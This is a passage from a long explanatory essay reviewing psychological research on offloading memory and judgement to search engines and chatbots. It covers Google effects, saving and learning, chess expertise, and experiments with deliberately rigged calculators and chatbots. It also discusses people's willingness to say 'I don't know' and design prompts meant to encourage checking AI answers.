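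In their meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and report a moderate overall effect. But the comparisons covered very different things, including how highly people rate their own memory and what brain scans show during searches. The individual effects range from −0.85 to 4.38, on a scale where 0.8 already counts as large, so the average is hard to interpret. Gong and Yang also state that people with a larger knowledge base are less susceptible to the effect. This would matter a great deal for the argument about checking, but none of the factors they tested, such as region, age and the proportion of men, measures what people knew, so it is better to treat the claim as a guess for now.

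### What people gain by saving

Forgetting saved information would be worthwhile if it helped people remember something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone tested this in a 2015 study in *Psychological Science*. An early version of the paper, *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, describes an experiment in which 20 students opened a file with ten nouns and studied it for 20 seconds. They then either saved the file, which meant they could look at it again before being tested on it, or closed it without saving. Next, they studied a second file with ten more nouns. Students remembered 43% of the second list when they had saved the first and 33% when they had not, a difference of one word.

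The benefit disappeared in a further experiment with 48 students when saving was unreliable, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*. It also disappeared when the first file held only two words, Scientific American reports. A likely explanation is that a long list interferes with learning the next one, and that people who trust the saved copy can stop rehearsing the first list. Runge and colleagues (2021) found the benefit again in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, along with evidence that people take in new material better after saving the old. In one of their three experiments, people also remembered the saved words less well.

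Other kinds of saving seem to harm memory without bringing the same benefit. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven experiments in which a total of 892 students looked at works of art and took screenshots of some of them. Taking screenshots clearly worsened their memory of the art. It did not help them remember where they had seen a picture, do arithmetic afterwards or recognise the pictures that came next. The only gain was a modest improvement in recalling a second set of pictures, which appeared only under very specific conditions and with very lenient scoring.

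The results may differ because Storm and Stone's students were trying to memorise both lists, while most of the students who took screenshots were not trying to memorise anything. Saving the first list spared Storm and Stone's students effort that they could use on the second. Taking screenshots may have saved most of the other students no effort, or they may have had nothing else to use it on. If so, offloading facts to a chatbot helps a lawyer more when she uses the time to think about her client's case than when she goes straight on to the next question.

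A person also has to know that the knowledge is in the machine and not in their head. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching online makes this harder to tell. Some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why certain weather occurs, without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the other group had read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the searches had turned up nothing useful.

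These were ratings, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could explain the weather. In another experiment from 2015, however, Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko found that people with internet access were less willing to say they knew an answer. The two findings may be compatible, because people who can look up an answer immediately may want to be more certain before claiming to know it, while people who have just been searching may take credit for what they found. The inflated ratings are more worrying for AI, since someone who feels knowledgeable after an hour with a chatbot may see no need to check its answers.

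### Where to draw the line

*Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) uses cognitive load theory to divide mental work, rather than dividing it into storage and judgement. The theory, which is about how teaching can respect the limits of working memory, distinguishes the difficulty of the material itself (intrinsic load) from difficulty caused by how a task is set up, such as confusing instructions (extraneous load). Lodge and Loble call offloading beneficial when it removes extraneous load. For example, a student who lets a program check the grammar of her history essay has more attention left for structuring the argument. They call offloading detrimental, or outsourcing, when it removes the intrinsic work, as when she types "write me an essay".

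This line divides the storage half of the proposal. Lodge and Loble count retrieval, or recalling something from memory, as part of how students build knowledge. A pupil who looks up 1066 for the tenth time has offloaded only storage, but on their account she has still skipped work she needed to do.

There is good evidence that retrieving information from memory helps people learn it. In an experiment by Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt, students who practised recalling a text on sea otters knew it better a week later than students who drew diagrams of its ideas while looking at it. Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment as one of 21, and the result replicated. In a 2018 interview with UC Santa Cruz, Storm said that people who get used to Google retrieve less from their own memory and lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". Psychologists call these structures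 schemas, which are organised bodies of knowledge in which remembering one fact brings others to mind.

Lodge and Loble's distinction is more useful than the one between storage and judgement, but it doesn't sort tasks once and for all. The same grammar checker that helps the history student deprives a student of German of her exercise. A learner therefore has to know what she is supposed to be learning before she can tell which work to give away, and beginners often don't. Lodge and Loble want teachers to make much of this choice for them. They also think that students who use AI without such guidance tend to drift towards outsourcing, because its fluent answers make them feel that they have already understood. (A later section looks at school experiments that test this.)

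### Why judgement needs remembered facts

The main objection to the idea that people can look facts up and still rely on their own judgement comes from research on experts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that masters keep a small one. The master did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single unit, not because he had a better memory in general. Simon and Chase estimated that a master knows about 50,000 of these patterns.

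Three players is a tiny sample, and remembering a position is different from judging it. The link to judgement comes partly from earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. The best players considered better moves from the start than merely strong players did, but did not look much further ahead. If players think of good moves by recognising patterns, then a player who kept the patterns in a database instead of in memory would not know which one to look up.

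Chess also gives some support to people like Tapscott. Masters learn most of their patterns by playing and studying games rather than from lists, so the research supports the value of knowledge gained through use much more than the memorising of isolated dates. But this returns to the premise that people build knowledge by doing the work of the field, which is the work a chatbot can do for them.

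In *You Can Always Look It Up … Or Can You?* (2000), E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar who campaigned for teaching more facts in schools, argued that people need knowledge to make sense of what they look up. In one of his examples, a child read in a dictionary that "erode" can mean "eat out" and wrote that her family erodes a lot. Chatbots have weakened this argument, because the child could now ask a good model whether her sentence sounds right and get an explanation of why it doesn't. But she would have to suspect a mistake before she asked, and nothing in the dictionary entry would make her suspect one.

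Barbara Oakley and colleagues argue in *The Memory Paradox* (2025) that people notice a wrong answer because the brain constantly predicts what will come next and reacts when the prediction fails. Someone who knows roughly what 40 times 50 should be will stop when a calculator shows 200, while someone with no expectation will copy the number down. They add that practice gradually turns facts people can state into fast, automatic knowledge, and that looking things up every time interrupts this process.

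They also link falling IQ scores in several rich countries to offloading and to schools' turn away from memorisation. This part of their case is much weaker. In Norway, scores began to fall among men born in the mid-1970s, who took the test as conscripts before Google existed. Changes in teaching could still have contributed, but so could many other things. The argument about checking doesn't depend on the IQ claim.

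### A dose that looks right

Doctors prescribe low-dose methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, to be taken once a week. The same dose taken every day can be fatal. Suppose a chatbot drafts a twelve-medicine plan for a patient leaving hospital and lists methotrexate as 15 milligrams once daily. 15 milligrams is a common weekly dose, so the amount is normal. Most of the other medicines are taken daily, so the mistake makes the plan look more consistent.

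Two nurses read the plan. One remembers that methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly, so she stops at that line. She doesn't remember the maximum dose and doesn't need to, because she now knows to look it up. The other nurse is careful and reasons well, but he never learned that methotrexate is weekly, or has forgotten it. He checks that no medicine appears twice and that the quantities add up. Both checks pass, and he has no reason to question the methotrexate line.

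The nurse could look up all twelve medicines in a reference book. At three minutes each, this would take over half an hour, but it would catch the error. Looking things up can therefore replace remembering if a person checks everything, and a hospital should require that for a few dangerous medicines. But few people will do it for every plan, and if they did, the chatbot would save them little time. Remembering the fact is valuable because the nurse then knows which line to check.

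Prescribing systems can make methotrexate weekly by default and flag any daily order, which is a better safeguard than a tired nurse's memory. This works because the mistake is well known and somebody wrote a rule for it. For mistakes that nobody has anticipated, including new ones that a chatbot makes, a person still has to notice that something is odd. Asking the chatbot to check its own plan may also help, but it could repeat the error, and a nurse who doesn't know the relevant fact would again be unable to tell.

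### Which facts can stay outside the head

The example of the two nurses suggests a way to sort facts. People can safely leave a fact in a reference work if they will notice when they need it and can find it quickly in a source independent of the chatbot. The maximum dose of methotrexate meets this test for a nurse who already has doubts about the line. So do telephone numbers, the exact melting point of a metal and the order of a programming command's inputs. If a programmer gets the order wrong, the program will often fail at once with an error message.

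The facts worth remembering are those that help a reader notice errors in other statements. They include rough sizes, the order of major events, which things normally go together, and exceptions that can do serious harm. By this standard, the date 1066 was a bad example for Tapscott to choose. If a chatbot writes that William the Conqueror ordered a survey of his new kingdom in 1058, a reader who remembers that he conquered England in 1066 can see that the date is wrong. Most people can look up the date of the survey (he ordered it in 1085), because remembering it would help them catch far fewer errors.

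Einstein could leave the speed of sound to a textbook because he knew so much related physics. If a misprint had given 34 metres per second instead of about 340, that figure would mean thunder takes half a minute to travel one kilometre, which he would hardly have believed. Someone who knows little physics benefits just as much from looking up the correct number, but would lack the knowledge to catch the misprint.

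What a person needs to remember, rather than look up, depends on what they have to check. An accountant, for example, doesn't need to remember anything about the drug methotrexate. It also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so even a rare exception is worth remembering if forgetting it could kill someone. People can't choose what to remember until they have learned a fair amount, because beginners don't know which facts will expose errors. Beginners therefore have good reason to remember more than they will eventually need.

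### When the chatbot puts the facts together

A search engine mostly returns pages, which the user still has to read, compare and combine. A chatbot does that work for the user, so it takes over part of the judgement that people were meant to keep under the original proposal. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun examined this difference in seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot's summaries or by following links from an ordinary web search. Then they wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

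People who had used the chatbot felt that they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found it less helpful and were less inclined to follow it. Melumad and Yun also tested whether the chatbot had simply given people less to learn. The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, and when both used Google but one group got its AI summary and the other its links. Adding web links to a chatbot's answers didn't help much either, because people who already had a summary showed little interest in opening them.

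The size of the project and the random assignment make this stronger evidence than surveys of heavy AI users. The result is consistent with the idea that people learn a subject partly by working out how its pieces fit together. But the advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who feels less involved may write a short, dull answer despite knowing more, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbot users would be worse at spotting a false claim about gardening. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when someone uses the summary as a starting point and then argues with it. Participants could ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked, though, and their advice was still shallower on average.

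Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT studied essay writing in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They divided 54 people into three groups to write short essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tool. Participants wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (EEG). Signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly coordinated in people who wrote unaided, less so in those who used the search engine, and least in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

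The result about quotations is striking but not very surprising, because people remember sentences better when they have composed them. It shows that the ChatGPT users remembered little of their essays, but not how much they had learned about the subject. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Less coordination may mean only that people did less mental work during those 20 minutes. It isn't evidence of damage, and Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to write that AI makes people stupid.

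Only a fourth session tested what happened when people changed tools. Former ChatGPT users now wrote unaided, and their brain signals were less coordinated than those of the unaided group had been in its third session. That could be a lasting effect of ChatGPT, but practice alone could also explain it, because the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, whereas the unaided group had done so twice before its third session. Only 18 people came back for the fourth session, nine for each direction of the switch. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticise the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in how the paper reports its results. Melumad and Yun's experiments, which have almost two hundred times as many participants, deserve much more weight.

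### Technology and ageing

In 2025 Jared Benge and Michael Scullin pooled studies of more than 411,000 adults with an average age of almost 69. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who didn't. Studies that followed people for several years also found slower decline among the users. These findings are the opposite of what one might expect if decades of offloading wore down the mind in general.

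Some of this association probably arises because people whose memory is failing give up on computers, and because users tend to be richer and better educated. It remained when researchers adjusted for such differences, though these adjustments are never complete. Learning to use new devices may also be good mental exercise. The results make it hard to believe that ordinary digital technology causes dementia, which some commentators had feared.

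These studies are less relevant to chatbots. Most of the people in them grew up and went through their careers before they had such tools, and hardly any of the research covers generative AI. Benge and Scullin also looked at general abilities, such as memory and attention, not the field-specific knowledge people need to check answers.

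## When the tool is made to give wrong answers

Remembering that methotrexate is a weekly drug helps a nurse only if she stops when she reads a wrong answer about it. To find out how often people do stop, psychologists give them a tool that works normally on some questions and gives wrong answers on others. The experimenters know which answers are wrong, so they don't have to rely on what people say about how carefully they check.

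### A calculator that adds 15%

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave university students six short maths problems and an on-screen calculator, and told them they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the right answer on the third and fifth problems. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 minus 1,942, and 648 instead of about 564 for 6,766 divided by 12. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they typed the calculation in again or overruled the calculator and entered the right answer.

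Among students who used the calculator on these problems, 21% showed suspicion about the subtraction and 7% about the division. Only four of the 120 mentioned anything odd when asked for feedback at the end. University students can presumably subtract 1,942 from 1,994 on paper, so most of those who accepted 60 could have caught the error but didn't check.

The second experiment raised the calculator's error to 120%, because adding 30%, 60% or 90% had made little difference in small trial runs. The subtraction now came out as 114. Suspicion rose to 61% for the subtraction but only to 15% for the division. Half of the 120 students saw the problems as bare sums and half as stories, in which the subtraction gave the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. LaCour and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that the larger error by itself made no clear difference. The extra suspicion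 came mainly from students who had read the stories. This makes sense because everyone knows that 114 is an unlikely age for a grandmother, whereas noticing the error in a bare subtraction requires a rough idea of the answer.

An estimate provides that rough idea. For example, 38 × 52 is close to 40 × 50, so the answer must be near 2,000 (it is 1,976). A calculator that added 120% would show 4,347, which is obviously wrong. One that added 15% would show 2,272, which is harder to reject because the user has to see that rounding 38 up and 52 down almost cancel out, so the true answer can't be that far from 2,000. The user can also check the last digit. Since 8 × 2 is 16, the answer must end in 6, and 2,272 doesn't. A wrong answer of 1,986 would pass both checks, but few mistakes would. Each check takes seconds, but only for someone who knows their multiplication tables.

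Students also took a test of numeracy, meaning how well they understood and used numbers. Those with higher scores used the calculator as much as the others did, but in all three experiments they were more likely to notice when it was wrong. LaCour and colleagues explain this with a "passive threshold", which is how strange an answer has to look before someone who isn't deliberately checking notices it. Earlier research had found that students almost never estimate an answer first and seldom examine it afterwards, so most errors go unnoticed unless they look strange enough. Knowledge seems to lower the threshold, which supports the premise that finding errors takes domain knowledge, although more numerate students may also have been more careful in general.

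Two simple remedies failed. A four-second delay before the calculator showed an answer, which might have given students time to estimate, had no effect. In a third experiment, the researchers offered $5 gift cards to 12 of the top 15% of performers. Students in this experiment scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the earlier experiments, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator than students in the second experiment, who saw the same errors but were offered no prize.

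A few $5 gift cards are a weak incentive, though. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* adds that people have no reason to suspect a calculator and can't spend their lives deciding whether to trust every tool. That is a fair defence of the students, because calculators almost never get the arithmetic wrong. But people sometimes press the wrong key or choose the wrong operation, and then a working calculator gives an answer as wrong as the rigged one did.

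### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) rigged a chatbot to give wrong answers. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their predictions in advance, with 1,372 people in all. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

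The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and appeared next to each puzzle. People could ask it whatever they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who consulted it must have been larger. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article from the researchers' own business school, loosely describes the figures as results for people who consulted the chatbot.

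When people did consult the chatbot, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Someone who had already decided that the ball costs 10 cents, and then got the same answer from the chatbot, counts as having followed it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

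People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it. The chatbot users' confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. Nobody told them how they were doing, so they could only have learned of the errors by noticing them themselves.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender and contrast it with offloading, which they define more narrowly than usual as handing over a task while staying in charge of the reasoning. (The usual definition covers both.) Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot ended up with its wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. In another 19.7%, people overruled the chatbot and got the puzzle right, and in the remaining 7.1% they overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification is rough, since someone could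 think hard about a wrong answer and still accept it.

### Less time, more money and who resisted

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they wanted. On one puzzle that everyone had to do without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The chatbot could make up for this only when it was right. Among people with the time limit who opened it at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when it gave right answers and 12.1% when it gave wrong ones. Among those who opened it once or never, accuracy was 34.0%. Since people chose how much to use the chatbot, these groups may have differed in other ways.

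In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group that got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

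This is the best evidence in the three experiments that many people who accept a wrong answer could do better. But Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback may well have mattered more, because people who have just learned that the chatbot was wrong have a good reason to check it next time. Few people get such immediate feedback on each AI answer they accept at work.

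People who said they trusted AI were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, and people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. But the individual experiments were less consistent than the pooled results. In the second experiment, neither need for cognition nor reasoning ability reliably predicted whether people would follow the chatbot once they had opened it. Both are general traits, and Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people had learned anything that would help with these puzzles.

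### When following the chatbot pays

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own numbers show why. Let B be a person's accuracy without the chatbot, R their accuracy when it is right and W their accuracy when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right a fraction p of the time, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, their average accuracy with it is

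p × R + (1 − p) × W

Average accuracy with the chatbot equals B when p = (B − W) / (R − W). In the first experiment, that is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5), or 14.3 / 39.5, which is about 36%. Access to the chatbot would therefore raise average accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right about half the time, so people who had it solved more problems overall, roughly 51% compared with 45.8% for people who didn't. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69%.

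The same calculation for the third experiment gives a different answer for people who had a reason to try hard:

| Group | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

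People who received money and feedback were the best at rejecting wrong advice, yet they needed the most reliable chatbot to benefit from it, because they could solve so many puzzles without it. The unaided figures for the third experiment are less certain because they come from one puzzle per person. In general, a competent person has more to lose from a poor assistant. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system "doesn't harm you when it's wrong". For such a system, W would be no lower than B, and even a chatbot that was seldom right would do no damage.

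The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the chatbot is, which is doubtful. Someone who sees one wrong answer in a hundred will probably check less than someone who sees fifty. But even if people missed every puzzle the chatbot missed, a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would still leave them far above 45.8%.

A more serious problem is that average accuracy counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose a clerk who pays invoices by hand makes five mistakes in every hundred, each costing £10 to put right. An AI system makes only one mistake in a hundred, but that mistake sends £1,000 to a fraudster. The AI is more accurate, at 99% to the clerk's 95%, but its mistakes cost £1,000 per hundred invoices, compared with £50 for the clerk's. Average accuracy is a sensible measure for a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but for a plan with twelve medicines, it matters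 much more which errors get through.

The calculation also treats unaided accuracy as fixed. If people got worse at puzzles because they always asked the chatbot, B would fall, and so would the break-even point. They would then have more reason to rely on the chatbot but be less able to tell when it was wrong. Surrender could therefore be rational at every step and still leave someone unable to check the chatbot's answers. Each of these experiments was a single session, so none of them tests whether this happens.

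### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people who can't check an answer still decline to give one when they have AI. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model that got nearly all of them wrong.

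In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions about films, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. A later experiment also measured accuracy. People with AI answered correctly 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but average confidence was about 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know", so answering made sense only for people who were more than 50% sure. People with AI asked for less advice when money was at stake and got more answers right (17%), but they still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time. Their confidence ratings averaged 73.5%, if read as percentages, so their mistake was being too confident rather than answering when they felt unsure.

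When the researchers reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, and those without it said so 41% of the time. The effect also held when the advice appeared on screen unprompted, as summaries now often do above search results. With no money at stake, people who saw this advice said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw none.

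These figures make the participants look more foolish than they were. Stronger models often answered most of the film questions correctly, and nobody told the participants that theirs was a weak one. People who have had good answers from chatbots would reasonably expect another good one. The participants couldn't tell from the answer itself that the model was unreliable on this subject.

### What puzzles and trivia leave open

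In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw described his experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". Their main limitation for the argument about checking is that the puzzles need very little domain knowledge. Anyone who can add can confirm that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents, if they suspect the first answer and spend a minute on it.

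The experiments therefore show mostly that people don't check, rather than that they can't. In the third experiment, money and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%, so about a fifth of the answers had been wrong for lack of effort or attention. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because people couldn't solve the puzzle. None of these researchers told people that an answer was wrong and paid them to find the error, which would have distinguished people who didn't check from people who couldn't.

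The film questions have the opposite limitation. People who don't remember a uniform can't work out its colour however hard they think, and no general expertise in cinema would help much. Medicine, law and programming fall between these extremes, because a trained person can often see from other things they know that an answer must be wrong. Of the rigged tools, the calculator comes closest to this, since numerate students noticed more of its errors. (Experiments that plant errors in front of trained experts are a better test and have a section of their own.)

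The rigged tools were also wrong unusually often, and Shaw and Nave chose the most tempting wrong answer for each puzzle, which should make people more likely to accept it. A real model's mistakes may be easier to spot, or harder because they are in a part of the answer that the user never thinks about. The 79.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use.

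### Who says they check

Surveys come closer to ordinary use, but they rely on people's own accounts. In a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, presented at the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, 319 people described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The remaining effort shifted from producing information to verifying it and fitting it together, according to a summary of the survey in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026).

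Lee and colleagues also found that people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more critical thinking. This would make sense if competent people check more, but an hour with a chatbot can apparently make people more confident without making them more competent. The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking may also have a benign explanation. Someone who has seen AI reformat tables correctly a hundred times has good reason to be confident and put in little effort when using it for that task.

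Another weakness of self-reports is that people who adopt an answer without thinking may not notice that they did. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their own critical thinking about equally in all conditions, although their measured performance differed substantially. If this is common, surveys will miss many of the people who accept answers without thinking.

Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, which linked frequent AI use to lower critical-thinking scores, also relied on self-reports. Gerlich argues that offloading explains the link, because people who used AI more also offloaded more, and those who offloaded more scored lower. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less opened the chatbot more often, which gives some direct support to the rival explanation that people who dislike hard thinking are drawn to AI.

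### Making people think first

If people can often check an AI's answers but don't, a tool could push them to. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they settle on a conclusion. Designers of AI tools call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. One asks users why the AI's suggestion might be wrong before they can accept it, and another makes them give their own answer before they see the AI's.

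Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs of this kind in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and Shaw and Nave's experiments found that such people were already more resistant to the AI's wrong answers.

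Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tried prompting people at an earlier stage. They had 297 people in the United States write two workplace briefs with an AI system, one of them about a four-day week for city employees. Before the AI drafted the first brief, about half the participants had to fill in panels with the brief's intended message, readers and purpose. The panels then helped them break the task into parts. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

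People who had used the panels wrote better first briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect. They spent about 28 minutes on the brief, compared with 16 for the others, found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. On the second brief they took no longer than the others and still did slightly better, by 0.21 standard deviations. Another AI model did most of the marking, and its marks agreed only moderately with those of human markers, but human marks on a sample of the briefs showed a larger benefit.

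Three days later, 65% of those who had used the panels could say what their first brief was about, compared with 46% of the rest. Only about half the participants came back for this test, so the figures are uncertain. It is still remarkable that so many could not name the topic of a document they had submitted under their own name.

Setting goals before seeing a draft, like estimating 38 × 52 before pressing the equals key, gives a person an expectation to compare with what the machine produces. This may also explain why LaCour and colleagues' four-second delay had no effect, since it gave students time to form an expectation but did not make them form one. But Kewenig and colleagues measured the quality of the writing, not whether people caught more errors. Someone can know exactly what a brief should achieve and still miss a false statistic in it. To test whether setting goals helps people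 catch errors, researchers would have to plant a false statistic in the draft and see whether people who had set goals first were more likely to find it.

Getting people to use such prompts could be harder than designing them. When writing the second brief, 40% of participants pasted in a large part of the task description as their instruction to the AI, even though the best briefs could win a £20 bonus. More than a third of those who had just used the panels did this. An employer can make the panels compulsory, but people can still fill them in with little thought.

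## Does knowing the subject help?

Researchers can test whether knowledge protects people from a chatbot's mistakes by giving the same task and the same chatbot to people who know the subject and people who don't. The closest thing to such a test grew out of an experiment on people who knew little about the subject. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend, Paul, on whether to use sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles. Paul worried that these tiny grains of zinc oxide or titanium dioxide, which reflect ultraviolet light, might harm his health. The researchers excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might already have known the answer. They randomly assigned 44 students to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 to Google. Everyone researched the question for 20 minutes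 and then wrote a recommendation without notes.

Students who used ChatGPT found the task easier, rating the difficulty of the material at 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.43 for the Google group. But they gave Paul fewer reasons. The researchers had a list of seven relevant points, such as that a coating can make the particles safer, or that sprays are riskier because people may inhale them. The Google group mentioned 1.87 of these on average and the ChatGPT group 1.20, and nobody in either group mentioned more than four. The choice of tool accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, a fairly large effect for this kind of study.

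Stadler and colleagues think that the Google group learned more because they had to work harder to fit the information together. The two groups differed most in their ratings of this kind of effort (4.79 for Google and 3.14 for ChatGPT), and in an exploratory analysis these ratings could account for the whole difference in quality. This evidence is less conclusive than it seems, because one of the statements used to measure effort was that it was difficult to connect the central content, and a student might agree with that simply because Google's results were disorganized. The Google group may also have found more of the seven points.

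A more important limitation for the argument about checking is that the score counts points regardless of whether the advice was right. One student could earn a point for writing that the risks are low, and another for writing that they are high or uncertain. Stadler and colleagues measured how much students took away from 20 minutes of research. They did not test whether ChatGPT told anyone something false, or whether anyone noticed.

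A follow-up by Stadler and others, the preprint *Redistributing Epistemic Labor* (2026), added a comparison between medical students and social science students. They researched the same question about sunscreen, using either Google or ChatGPT with the newer GPT-4 model. Both groups found the task easier with ChatGPT. The social science students again justified their advice better after using Google, but the medical students justified theirs better after using ChatGPT.

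The blog post *Cognitive Offloading to AI* explains this as a division of labour in which ChatGPT found the information and the medical students did the reasoning. If so, they could do that reasoning only because they already knew a lot of medicine. This is plausible, and the reversal is hard to explain by saying that medical students are cleverer, since that should have helped them with Google too. But they may have differed in other ways, such as how often they used chatbots, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The medical students could also have done better by asking ChatGPT better questions, without catching any errors. The result is therefore good evidence that knowing a subject helps people use a chatbot, but only indirect evidence that they need that knowledge to check its answers.

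### High scores without knowledge

Another study seems to show the opposite, that a chatbot can make up for not knowing the subject. Naeem (2026), in *Comparing AI-Assisted Problem-Solving Ability With Internet Search Engine and e-Books*, tested 100 medical students in Aligarh, India, on pharmacology, the study of medicines. Half were about to start their pharmacology course. The others had passed it two or three months earlier, after 230 hours of teaching. Every student answered four sets of 20 multiple-choice questions, with 15 minutes for each set and a different source of help each time. These were their average scores out of 20:

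| Source of help | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Pharmacology e-book | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Google | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 13.2 | 15.4 |

Students who had never studied pharmacology scored 13.24 with ChatGPT, higher than the 12.14 that students with a year of training scored with Google. ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 5 points to about 2.

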